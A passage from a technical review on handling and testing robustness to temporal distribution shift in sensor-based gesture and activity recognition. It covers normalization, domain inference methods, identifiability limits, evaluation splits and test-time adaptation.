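| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| EIIL and RevIN | 0.799 | 0.483 | 0.085 | 0.218 |

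Compared with ordinary training, EIIL cut the error on flu-like illness by 45% and RevIN cut it by 78%. On exchange rates, none of the domain-based methods helped, while RevIN cut the error by 42%. With RevIN already in use, inferring domains made almost no difference. It lowered the error by 2% on one dataset, left it unchanged on another and raised it slightly on the other two.

Zhao and colleagues chose series with a strong shift and left out traffic and weather data because these are nearly stationary. Their network had no built-in normalization. PatchTST, a newer network that does, had an average error of about 0.76 on flu-like illness with ordinary training, slightly lower than any of the errors in the table. So the shift that the domain-based methods were meant to handle consisted mostly of changes in level and spread, which normalization handles much more simply.

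Some shift remained after normalization. Zhao and colleagues' method, ShifTS, combines RevIN with a search for patterns in related variables whose connection to the target stays the same over time. It lowered the error on flu-like illness further, from 0.815 to 0.668. On exchange rates it improved on RevIN alone by only 1%, and a more elaborate form of normalization did better than both.

It's uncertain how far this carries over to recognising gestures and activities. A forecast needs the level of the series, which RevIN can restore at the end, but a classifier may need the level as evidence. Muscle strength helps distinguish a fist from a relaxed hand, and the direction of gravity helps distinguish standing from lying down. Rescaling every window separately would remove this information. Rescaling over several minutes would keep more of it, as long as each period contains a similar mix of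 activities.

Normalization also can't correct changes that affect more than a signal's level and spread. Refitting the electrodes seems to have caused such changes in Odeyemi and Zhang's EMG tests. Normalization might help more within a single recording, where sweat and fatigue gradually change signal strength.

The DIVERSIFY experiments on forearm EMG don't settle this question. Lu and colleagues scaled the data once, using the minimum and maximum of the whole dataset, which preserves every difference in signal strength between people and between minutes. Some of the variation that DIVERSIFY learned to ignore may have been these simple differences in strength. Ordinary training on data rescaled for each person, or for each few minutes of recording, would show how much of the 9.7-point gain could still be due to the hidden domains.

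## When can hidden domains not be recovered from the data?

Two algorithms can sort the same windows into different domains, and the data may contain no reason to prefer either result. From windows and their classes alone, no algorithm can in general identify which features have a stable relation to the class, however many windows it gets. It also needs an assumption or extra information. The time of each window can supply that information, but only if the class doesn't also depend on time.

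### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, one of the methods that COGS was compared with. It starts from a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way. If Φ(x) stands for the features a model extracts from an example x, those features are invariant across two domains e₁ and e₂ when

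E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every h.

The equation holds when examples with the same features have the same average label in both domains. EIIL keeps the reference model fixed and gives every training example a probability of belonging to each of two domains. It adjusts these probabilities to violate the equation as much as possible. It then trains a new model on the resulting domains with a method such as IRM or GroupDRO.

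The main test used coloured digits, much like the synthetic videos in WOODS. The model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The designers flipped a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape is right 75% of the time. Its colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. With ordinary training, the model learns to rely on colour. For that model, the split that violates the equation most puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one domain and the rest in the other. Colour is then right 100% of the time in one domain and never in the other, a much sharper contrast than 90% against 80%, while shape is right 75% of the time in both.

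Invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 68.4% with the inferred domains and 65.5% with the hand-made ones, while ordinary training scored 13.8%. The 2.9-point gap between the two IRM scores is about as large as the variation between runs, and it shrank to 0.8 points when another team repeated the comparison. So inferred domains did at least as well as hand-made ones in this comparison. They have the best chance of doing better when the hand-made domains differ little from each other and the reference model relies on the unstable feature.

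That second requirement is the weak point. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape became the better predictor, so ordinary training learned shape. EIIL then split the data in a way that made shape look unstable and colour look stable, and it failed. With a reference model hand-coded to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature, and the training data don't show whether it has one.

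The objective also has useless solutions, such as putting each class in its own domain. That split violates the equation as much as any split can, but it leaves nothing invariant to learn. DIVERSIFY avoids this problem by removing information about the gesture from the features before it assigns windows to domains.

### Two worlds with the same pooled data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that this problem affects not just EIIL but every method that uses only pooled inputs and labels. Their example has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and two equally common classes, say a fist and a relaxed hand. Each feature indicates one of the gestures and is sometimes wrong.

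In world 1, A is right 75% of the time throughout, while B is right 80% of the time early on and 90% later. In world 2, B is right 85% of the time throughout, while A is right 80% of the time early on and 70% later. With 800 early and 800 late windows, the expected counts are:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, early | 480 | 120 | 160 | 40 |
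| World 1, late | 540 | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| World 2, early | 544 | 96 | 136 | 24 |
| World 2, late | 476 | 84 | 204 | 36 |
| Either world, pooled | 1,020 | 180 | 340 | 60 |

The pooled counts are identical, so an algorithm that doesn't know when the windows were recorded has to treat the two worlds alike. Suppose the unstable feature is later right only 10% of the time. A classifier that relies on A will then score 75% in world 1 and 10% in world 2, while one that relies on B will score 10% and 85%. Collecting more windows doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

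The general theorem covers any pooled distribution in which the unstable features are related to the class. Another process could always have generated the same distribution with different stable features, including at least one that was unstable in the original process.

Lin and colleagues also built both worlds from coloured digits. The standard version corresponds to world 1, with shape as A and colour as B. In the new version, colour is the stable feature. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

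| Method | Gets the true domains? | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

In both versions, colour is the better predictor in the pooled data, so ordinary training learns it and EIIL discards it. Only IRM, which is given the true domains, does well on both.

Inferring domains can still work, but success depends on an assumption about the data. EIIL relies on the easiest feature to learn being the unstable one. DIVERSIFY and COGS rely on the variation left after removing class information resembling future variation. Pooled data can't confirm either assumption.

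### What an extra variable has to provide

If we know which windows are early and which are late, we can tell the two worlds apart by checking which feature's accuracy changed. Lin and colleagues turned this into a method, also called ZIN, that divides the data using only an auxiliary variable Z, such as time. It looks for the division ρ(Z) under which separate classifiers for each domain improve most on a shared classifier, and penalizes features that allow such an improvement.

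Let H(Y | X) be the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the class Y that remains once X is known. Let X_v be the stable features and X_s any one unstable feature. ZIN selects exactly the stable features if, along with some technical assumptions,

H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every division ρ, and

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for at least one division ρ.

The first line means that time adds no information about the class once you know the stable features. If this fails, ZIN drops some stable features. The second means that every unstable feature must visibly change its relation to the class under some division by time. ZIN keeps any unstable feature that doesn't, so both conditions are necessary for ZIN as well as sufficient. Lin and colleagues also proved that the first condition fails if the division can depend freely on the labels, or on each example separately, as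 it does in EIIL.

One experiment tested time as the auxiliary variable on artificial data. The stable feature agreed with the class in 90% of examples. The unstable feature agreed in 99.9% of examples in the first half and less often in the second. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst of four test domains.

| Unstable feature in the second half | ERM | EIIL | ZIN with time | IRM with true domains |
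|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57.3 | 16.8 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| 80% | 42.0 | 46.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| 90% | 23.4 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 |

When given the time of each data point, ZIN did almost as well as a method that was given the true domains. Both did worse as the change between the halves got smaller.

A test on house prices is more relevant to fixed splits. Lin and colleagues trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on later ones. They normalized prices within each building year, so the year alone was a weak predictor of the target. IRM with five fixed ten-year periods had a mean squared error of 0.446, slightly better than ordinary training at 0.476. ZIN, which learned its own division by building year, reached 0.334. This is decent evidence that a learned division by time can beat equal periods, though it comes from only one dataset and the two methods also differ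 in other ways.

The results also depend on which variable is used to divide the data. In a task on identifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN scored 66.1% on a new continent with location and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition.

Relying only on stable features can reduce accuracy, even when they are correctly identified. In the late part of world 1, A is right 75% of the time and B 90%, so anyone who knew this would use B. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, proved a more general result for a linear model in which the class generates the features. In every period, some classifier that also uses the changing features has a lower error than the best one limited to stable features. But finding this classifier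 for a future period requires knowing or predicting how the changing features will relate to the class by then.

### Testing for stability without finding the domains

It's possible to use time order without estimating any domains. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, consider a numerical target Y_t and a set of possible predictors. They assume that some unknown subset S* of the predictors satisfies

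Y_t = X_t^{S*} β + ε_t

at all times, with fixed coefficients β and independent, normally distributed noise ε_t of constant variance. The predictors themselves may drift or jump in any way.

The method fits one regression to the whole series for each subset of predictors. It then tests whether the relation stays the same over time, for example by comparing the coefficients and the noise variance between many pairs of time blocks. It keeps only the predictors that appear in every subset that passes. With tests at the 5% level, the probability that the result includes any predictor outside S* is at most 5%.

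The method is not guaranteed to find all of S*. It can return nothing, which is uninformative but not wrong. This happens if the predictors never change, because the empty subset passes, or if the equation for Y_t itself changes, because every subset should then fail.

Pfister and colleagues also show why finding the domains first by clustering is risky. Suppose Y is pure noise and X is the sign of Y plus independent noise. Clustering by the sign of X puts mostly positive values of Y in one group and mostly negative values in the other. The distribution of Y then differs between the groups although nothing in the process has changed. The same risk applies to sensor data, because sorting windows by their readings partly sorts them by gesture. Detecting change points in the readings has the same drawback.

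A grid of time blocks chosen in advance avoids this problem, since the noise can't influence where the cuts fall. In simulations with two hidden change points, a grid of ten points did nearly as well as the true change points. This supports using fixed cuts in time, provided that the method compares many blocks and doesn't treat each one as a true domain.

The method doesn't transfer directly to gesture recognition because it looks for causes of the target, and muscle readings are effects of the gesture. It would normally find none. The first condition for ZIN can still hold for such effects, but only if the mix of gestures stays constant over time.

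### Recovering hidden regimes from the order of the windows

Recovering the domains themselves is harder. *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (2021) points out that independent draws from a mixture do not determine its components. If muscle strength is spread evenly between 1 and 3, the data could come from a single state, or equally from two states, one giving values between 1 and 2 and the other between 2 and 3. Assuming a particular shape for each state, such as a normal distribution, can determine the components, but the answer then depends on how accurate that assumption is.

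Time order can replace the assumption about shape. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state follows a Markov chain and each window depends only on the current state. If the two states above each last for many windows, a value of 1.2 will usually have neighbours between 1 and 2. With a single state, its neighbours could lie anywhere between 1 and 3. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the sequence determines the distribution in each state under two conditions:

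- The matrix of transition probabilities has full rank. With two states, this fails only if the next state doesn't depend on the current one.
- The distributions of the states are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted combination of the others.

Identifiability concerns what unlimited data would reveal. With a finite recording, even identifiable states are difficult to learn when successive states are nearly independent. Very rare switches cause a different problem. The walker with two styles satisfies both conditions for identifiability, but if the walker rarely switches, a short recording will usually contain only one style.

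*Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) explains that the result relies on windows being independent of each other once the state is known. Overlap and autocorrelation violate this assumption, and a model that doesn't account for them may represent them as additional states.

Newer theory deals with part of this problem. In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) let each reading depend on the hidden regime and several earlier readings. For nonlinear relations with normally distributed noise, they proved that the data determine how the signal evolves in each regime and the number of regimes, which some earlier theories assumed was known. In *Flow-Based Non-stationary Temporal Regime Causal Structure Learning*, Rahmani and Frossard (2025) also infer the number of regimes, along with their boundaries, and allow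 noise that isn't normally distributed. Their regimes are unbroken periods, each with its own network of causal links.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition*, make no assumption about how regimes follow one another. In their model, hidden variables generate the readings, and each regime has its own rules for how one moment's hidden variables affect the next. They proved that the data determine the regime at every moment, apart from the names of the regimes, under three main assumptions:

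- Two successive readings are enough to determine the current regime.
- The fitted model uses no more links between hidden variables than the true process does.
- Any two regimes differ in at least one link.

Recovery is generally hard when two regimes have the same links but different strengths. An extension of the theorem covers some of these cases, but only when the links differ in mathematical form. Neither the theorem nor its extension applies if a linear link only weakens, for example from 0.9 to 0.5, which gradual fatigue could easily cause.

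On artificial data built to satisfy the assumptions, the method identified the regime correctly 98.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the best rival. In one video dataset, it labelled 52.9% of frames correctly, against 47.7% for the best earlier method. But the hidden regimes in the videos were the actions themselves, which correspond to the classes in sensor data, not the domains. The method also had some help from information such as the order of the actions. On a recording of mixed gestures, it might likewise identify the gestures before any drift within them.

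Methods still require very different assumptions. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) notes that one method needs causal links to keep the same order in every regime, while another needs the regimes to recur periodically.

### One class and one person

Temporal shift in the strict sense concerns one class and one person, so there is no relation between features and class to compare. A regime-switching model might still detect that someone's wrist extensions have changed, but wrist extensions alone don't show which features will continue to distinguish them from fists. Identifying those features requires data from at least two gestures, both recorded throughout the drift.

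The mix of gestures also has to stay constant over time. Suppose feature A is right for 75% of fists and 75% of relaxed hands, both early and late. If 80% of the early windows are fists, a window that A marks as a fist is one 92% of the time. If only 20% of the late windows are fists, that figure falls to 43%. A method like ZIN may then reject A as unstable, even though its accuracy for each gesture hasn't changed. Researchers can correct this by weighting the windows so that each gesture counts equally in every period. This doesn't work if the experimenter recorded each gesture in its own block, because some periods then have no windows of a given gesture to weight.

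A recording must also contain the kind of change that will matter later. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, showed that even correct domain labels may not be enough. They measure how differently the domains affect the unstable features with a number γ. If γ = 0, unlimited data may not reveal the stable features. In one of their models, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

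1 / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of domains. Halving the difference between domains therefore quadruples the data required. Doubling the number of domains halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. Cutting a nearly steady recording into twenty periods instead of four adds no information about what is stable.

The domains must also differ in enough ways. A recording where only the signal's strength drifts can reveal instability only in features that depend on strength. The electrodes usually stay in place during a recording, so a feature that depends on their exact position can look stable until the wearer takes the bracelet off. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds that recovery can fail if unstable features exactly make up for a stable one that the model has left out.

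Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems in which an exhaustive search would find the stable features but no fast algorithm could, assuming a plausible hardness conjecture holds. These are worst cases, and it's unclear whether muscle or motion data resemble them.

Recording several sessions, each with a mix of gestures, would address most of these problems, since every refit moves the electrodes while the gestures stay the same. The session number could then serve as the auxiliary variable. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) replaces predefined domain labels with a few examples from each environment, which also lets the model handle environments it hasn't seen. For a gesture decoder, those examples could be the first windows after the wearer puts the bracelet on, but they wouldn't capture drift that begins an hour later.

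## How should robustness to change over time be tested?

The right test depends on how people will use the system. A gesture wristband that works without calibration has to handle new users. If its owner calibrates it on Monday, it has to still work for that person on Friday. If the owner never calibrates it but wears it for months, it has to handle both a new user and changes in that user's signal.

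Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that a medical device that diagnoses new patients should be tested on people left out of training, while one that predicts a known patient's future should be tested on later data from the same patient. They compared two ways of splitting phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities. When they split the records at random, the error was about 2%, regardless of how many people they used. When they tested on people left out of training, the error was 27% after training on one person and about 7% after training on 29. Neither split estimates the error for a known person next month, which would require splitting each person's records by time.

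A model's results can differ a lot between known users and new users. In *Beyond Hearing* (2025), which describes earphones that record the body's electrical signals, a model scored 70.0% on new sessions from known users and 58.6% on new users.

### A two-by-two test

One design covers all three uses. Researchers record everyone in both an early and a later period, train a model only on early data from some of those people, and test it on four sets of data. The accuracies below are invented.

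| Model | Same people, early | Same people, later | New people, early | New people, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

The "same people, early" test uses repetitions left out of training. For model A, the later period costs 8 points and a new person costs 15. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy on new people in the later period would be 67%. It is 60%, so there is an interaction of

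(60 − 75) − (82 − 90) = −7 points.

Model A loses 8 points over time on people in its training data and 15 on new people. Model B loses 5 points in both cases, so it shows no interaction between time and whether the person is new. Both models score 67.5% on a test of new people that pools the two periods, though B is the better choice for someone who will wear the device for a long time without calibrating it.

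An interaction measured in percentage points can depend on the choice of scale. Model A's odds of being right fall from 9 to 4.6 for known people and from 3 to 1.5 for new people. Both odds roughly halve, so the interaction nearly disappears on the odds scale. The 15-point loss for new people still matters to users, but it doesn't prove that their signals drift more.

A model may also lose accuracy on later data because that data is harder to classify. To check this, researchers can train a second model on the same amount of later data and test it on the same later windows. If model A, trained on earlier data, drops from 90% to 82% and the second model scores 83%, only 1 of A's 8 lost points comes from the mismatch between periods. Tao and Chen's two-day EEG comparison used this control.

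Few published studies fill all four cells. *New Synthetic Goldmine* (2025) comes close with EMG recordings of hand movements. Accuracy was 57.8% with a random split, 52.6% on new people, 56.0% on a new recording stage, and 48.9% when both were new. The combined shift reduced accuracy by 8.9 points, while the two separate losses add up to 7.0. Scores varied by about 1 point between training runs, so the 1.9-point difference is only weak evidence of an interaction. A new stage is also not necessarily a later one, so these results provide little evidence about change over time.

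*GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) tests methods on later periods, using phone and fitness-tracker data from four annual ten-week studies. The task is to detect at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the methods, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Same people, end of the same ten weeks | Same people, another year | A year left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
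| Xu et al.-I | 69.1% | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| Reorder | 62.6% | 57.3% | 54.7% |

The method that was best within one study did no better than guessing on the same people in another year, so a test over a few weeks would have led researchers to choose the wrong method for long-term use. The drop may not be entirely due to time, because the comparison between years used only returning participants for training. The last column doesn't test only new people, since some participants took part in more than one year.

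### Safeguards and their costs

Every period should contain every class, in an order randomized separately for each person and period. Otherwise drift and class can become inseparable, as in the EEG and gas recordings made in blocks. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AESSI*, followed this rule when they recorded silently mouthed sentences with electrodes around the ears. Each session had ten blocks, each containing all 25 sentences once in random order. This is easy when a trial takes 6.5 seconds, but much harder for activities such as cycling or climbing stairs, where each change of activity means moving to another place.

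Each repetition should go entirely to either training or testing, and so should each session if the device will be taken off and put back on. Xu and colleagues held out the complete final session of six people who had each attended at least three. Their model averaged 92.2% on these sessions, where guessing would give 4%. Five of the six returned at least 21 days after their last recording. With new electrodes and a model frozen beforehand, the system recognised 245 of their 250 sentences. This is strong evidence that the system still works after a refit and a three-week gap, at least for people who have already recorded several sessions. A considerable drawback is that holding out one session of three removes a third of a person's data from training.

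Researchers should also leave a gap between training and test data that is long enough for the autocorrelation to fade. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring windows and fades geometrically with distance, it falls below 0.05 after 29 windows. With a new window every tenth of a second, a gap of three seconds is enough. Slower fluctuations, such as those in alertness, need a gap of minutes.

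The gap between training and test data must also be at least as long as the input. In GLOBEM, each example contains the previous four weeks of data, and the within-study test uses roughly the last two of ten weeks. At least half of each test input therefore comes from before the test period, and training examples can contain the same days. Removing the overlap would require a four-week gap, but a ten-week study is too short for that because almost no training examples would have a full four weeks of history.

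Researchers should select models using the last part of the training period instead of a random sample from all of it. At month t, for example, Madaan and colleagues built candidate models from what was available at month t − 1, compared them on held-out data from month t, and used the best setting for the months ahead. If the model will be used on new people, the validation data should also include people left out of training. Holding out the last part removes the most recent data from training, but researchers can retrain on the whole training period once they have chosen the settings. This validation can't detect a kind of change that first appears in the test period.

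Together, these rules use up a lot of data. Suppose 24 people attend three sessions each, for 72 sessions in total. Holding out six people entirely removes 18 sessions, and holding out everyone else's third session removes another 18. The "same people, early" test takes a fifth of what remains. That leaves about 29 sessions' worth of training data, or 40% of the total, and half of it has to serve as validation data while the researchers choose settings. They can rotate which six people they hold out so that each person is held out once, but this takes four times as much computing.

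### What to report

A single average doesn't show when a model fails or for whom. The most useful result is a plot of accuracy against the time since the last training data, with separate curves for known and new people. The plot should also show when the model was refit, because a sudden drop at a refit needs a different fix from a slow decline.

Accuracy in the worst period matters as well as mean accuracy, but the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten periods, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 75%. Researchers can correct for this by using half of the people in the test data to identify the worst period and the other half to measure accuracy in that period.

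Results can be just as uneven between individuals. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) compares large pretrained models on muscle signals and warns that an average score for new users can hide large differences between those users. In DB6, Odeyemi and Zhang found that a neural network beat a traditional classifier on a new day by 15 points on average, but one of the ten participants did better with the traditional classifier (0.652 against 0.598).

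Error bars should reflect the number of people and sessions, since windows from one session are not independent tests. For P people with S sessions each and n windows per session, the variance of the average accuracy is roughly

σ²_person/P + σ²_session/(PS) + σ²_window/(PSn).

Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points and between one person's sessions with a standard deviation of 5. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation for a single window is 40 points. With ten people, two sessions each and 500 windows per session, the variance of the mean accuracy is 6.4 + 1.25 + 0.16 = 7.8, so the standard error is 2.8 points. Treating all 10,000 windows as independent would give a standard error of only 0.4 points. Doubling the number of people lowers the standard error to 2.0 points, while doubling the number of windows per session barely changes it.

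The 98% from the return visits in AESSI is based on 250 trials. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 95% to 99%. But they came from five people. If all five errors came from one person's trials, the standard error over people would be 2 points, and the interval would reach down to about 92%.

Comparisons between models are more precise when every model is tested on the same people and the same split, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. *Beyond Hearing* pairs its comparisons this way because the split strongly affects the scores.

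Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different cuts and window lengths. A cut just before a strap slips can give a very different result from one just after it, and window length can change the ranking of methods, as it did for VREx in HAROOD. A method that leads with only one cut or window length hasn't shown much of an advantage.

### Testing, then training

Some systems receive correct labels during use and can keep learning. The natural test for them is sequential, with the model predicting each example or period before it trains on the true labels. This uses every example for both testing and training.

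This test is realistic only if labels arrive as quickly in use as they do in the experiment. Someone wearing a gesture decoder, for example, won't confirm every gesture. The comparison should also include a model that never updates, one that simply retrains on the latest data, and the rule that repeats the last label, which did well on the Electricity data. In Madaan and colleagues' tests on news, a model that was never updated had 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on later months than one updated with recent data.

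Training on each period t and testing on each later period τ gives a table of accuracies A(t, τ). *Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, proposes several ways to summarize it. All of them are calculated afterwards, and the main ones compare an old model with a reference model trained on the test period itself. The basic quantity is the temporal transfer ratio,

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

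with values above 1 cut to 1. The temporal adaptation score, or TAS, compares the averages over the next n periods:

TAS = Σ A(t, t+k) / Σ A(t+k, t+k), for k = 1 to n.

Low accuracy with a high TAS suggests that the later data are hard even for a model trained on them. On yearbook photos from around 1970, one model's accuracy fell from 99% on its training period to 77% on later periods, but its TAS was about 90%, so the reference models must have averaged about 86%. Of the 22 points lost, about 13 would come from harder photos and 9 from the model's age.

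The ratio improves on the raw gap, but it has weaknesses. A model that guesses between two classes scores 50% in every period and so gets a perfect TAS. Subtracting that 50% from both accuracies gives (77 − 50)/(86 − 50), so the yearbook model kept 75% of the achievable gain over guessing, not 90%. Each method is also compared with its own reference model, so a method can score higher because its reference model is weak. On satellite images, the Synaptic Intelligence method had a higher TAS than plain fine-tuning (80.1% against 75.9%) despite slightly lower accuracy on later years (26.8% against 27.1%). A period with few training examples may also have a poor reference model, which makes the period look harder than it is.

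Two further measures estimate how long a model lasts. The stability horizon is the largest h for which

g(t, t+h) ≥ δ.

By this formula, a model that fails after two years and recovers in the third has a horizon of at least three years. Counting up to the first failure would be safer. Fine-tuning had an average horizon of 5.1 years on the satellite images, but δ was 0.6, so a model could lose 40% of the reference accuracy and still count as stable.

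The drift horizon is the first h at which a running total S_h exceeds a limit λ, where S₀ = 0 and

S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε).

Changes smaller than ε don't add to the total. Improvements count as drift just as losses do, and harder data can also register as drift because the formula has no reference model. Iovine and colleagues describe crossing the threshold λ as statistically significant, but they set λ by hand and calculate no error rate. They found horizons of about six years for all the methods and interpreted this as a common limit to adaptation. However, the test covered only six years, and they entered a 7 whenever the total never crossed the threshold. Eight of the ten values for fine-tuning were 7s, so the apparent agreement may mostly reflect the length of the test.

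For body signals, the table A(t, τ) is probably more informative than any of these summaries, as long as the study reports it separately for known and new people.

### Models that adapt during the test

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model during use, based on the unlabelled data it receives. For example, *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* includes a method that gradually moves the averages and variances inside a network towards those of the new session, without changing the rest of the network. At each moment, the method can use only the samples received so far.

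The order of the test data matters much more for these models than for fixed ones. Many of them standardize each feature using the mean and standard deviation of a batch of recent examples. In real use, 64 consecutive windows may all record walking, so standardizing them can remove evidence about the activity, just as rescaling a short stretch of signal can.

In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on corrupted photographs from ten classes. They tested each method on a shuffled stream and on one where images of the same class tended to appear close together. The table gives the error in per cent.

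| Method | Shuffled | Ordered in runs |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| TENT | 18.8 | 76.4 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 |

TENT, which normalizes by batch and then makes the model's predictions more confident, more than halves the error on shuffled data but nearly doubles it on ordered data. LAME adjusts only the output probabilities and helps only on ordered data. NOTE avoids TENT's problem with ordered data by learning from a small memory of past examples, balanced by predicted class. Testing only on shuffled data would have led people to choose TENT for uses where it increases error.

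Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern on HARTH, a set of motion recordings from people's daily lives. With the recordings in their natural order, NOTE cut the error on new people from 62.6% to 51.0%, while TENT raised it slightly.

NOTE did much worse in a later comparison on HARTH. Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, trained on one person and tested on another, for six pairs of people. NOTE lowered the average macro-F1 from 66.9 to 55.7, and for one pair from 96.5 to 56.9. Gong and colleagues had trained on 15 people together, which may explain part of the difference. NOTE's original success doesn't guarantee that it is safe to use with another model.

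Zhou, Xie and Jie also tested three other methods with the windows in their true order, with blocks of 32 windows shuffled, and with all windows shuffled. COA-HAR was designed for activity recognition. OATTA learns which activities tend to follow each other, and SIGHT, their own method, assumes that an activity continues until the readings change sharply. These are the macro-F1 scores on HARTH:

| Method | True order | Shuffled blocks | Fully shuffled |
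|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| COA-HAR | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| OATTA | 71.1 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| SIGHT | 76.7 | 76.2 | 75.1 |

Shuffling hides most of the damage that COA-HAR does in real use, but it affects SIGHT much less, which is surprising for a method built around temporal order. On HARTH, SIGHT gains 9.8 points in the true order and 8.2 in random order, so most of its benefit there must come from something other than temporal order. On CAPTURE-24, a larger set of wrist recordings, shuffling reduces the gain from 7.4 points to 3.4, so order matters more there.

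None of these results shows that a method can handle temporal shift in the strict sense. The models were tested on new people, so they could improve by adjusting to each person, even if that person's signal never changed. They could also improve by exploiting the fact that activities last a while or that some are more common than others. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) usefully treats the long-run change in the distribution and the short-run similarity between neighbouring samples as separate properties of a stream. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which introduced OATTA, varies the order by resampling the same images into random, "sticky" and changing sequences. Researchers could do much the same with body signals by rearranging whole bouts of activity.

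The two-by-two design can then show whether adaptation helps with change over time. Suppose adaptation adds 6 points for known people in the later period. If it also adds 6 in the early period, it is a general improvement unrelated to drift. If it adds only 1 in the early period, the extra 5 points later are evidence that it corrects for the change, provided both periods have the same mix and order of activities. The test should score the first prediction for each window, since a model that revises its answers after seeing later windows would be no use for controlling a device. Smoothing a fixed model's predictions over time would be a simple baseline.

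### Objections to finer tests

Splitting data by person and by period can leave very few examples in each cell. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Varoquaux warns that small test sets give fragile estimates and recommends repeatedly holding out 10% to 20% of the data. Holding out more data also weakens the model. In Saeb and colleagues' experiment, the error on new people was 9% when they trained on half of the 30 people and 7% when they trained on all but one. A strict test can therefore overestimate the error of a final product trained on everyone.

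These are good reasons to use two or three periods instead of ten, and to pool people when estimating the average effect of time. They are weaker reasons for going back to a single pooled score. Small cells give uncertain estimates, but their error bars show that uncertainty. A single pooled score is more precise, but it estimates a different quantity.

Little, another contributor, objects to a general rule of holding out people. If each person's data form a separate cluster, the training and test data have different distributions, and a model may do badly because it never saw that part of the pattern. But the test needs to include this difference if a device has to work for new people. Little argues more convincingly that a different split can't repair a confounded dataset, such as one where all the healthy participants are younger than the patients. Little suggests running both kinds of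 split and investigating any large difference between them, which the two-by-two design does by default.

Three cuts, three gaps and three window lengths make 27 versions of the test, and a researcher could publish only the one where a favoured method wins. The best protection is to name one main version before seeing any test results, run every method on as many versions as the budget allows, and report the full range of results.

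Papers become harder to compare if each uses its own periods. Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by publishing fixed lists of training and test windows and keeping the familiar split by person as one of the tests. Researchers can also release each model's prediction for every test window, along with the person, session and recording time. Others could then regroup the results by any period without retraining, though changing the training period would still require new models.
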